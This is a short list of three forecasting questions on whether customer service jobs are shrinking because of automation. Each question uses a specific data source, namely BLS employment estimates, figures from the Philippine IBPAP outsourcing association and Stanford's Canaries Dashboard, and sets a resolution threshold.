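1. Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey put the number of customer service representatives in May 2027 below 2.45 million? The estimate should appear in 2028. The threshold is about halfway between the recent pace of decline and the bureau's own projection. If the postings rebound reflects real demand for agents, the answer should be no.

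2. Will the Philippine association IBPAP report fewer than 1.90 million workers for 2028 and revenue above $43.7 billion? Both figures should appear in 2029. The first is the workforce in 2025, and the second is 2025 revenue plus 3% annual inflation. A smaller workforce earning more in real terms would point to automation, or to a move into more expensive services. If both figures grow, demand is winning. A yes to the first question and a growing Philippine workforce would suggest that American jobs had moved abroad.

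3. Will Stanford's Canaries Dashboard show fewer customer service representatives in every age group over 30 in December 2027 than in December 2026, within the same release? The data should be available early in 2028. So far these groups have grown while the youngest have shrunk. If they start to shrink too, either bots have reached the contacts that experienced agents handle, or demand for those contacts has stopped growing fast enough to protect them.
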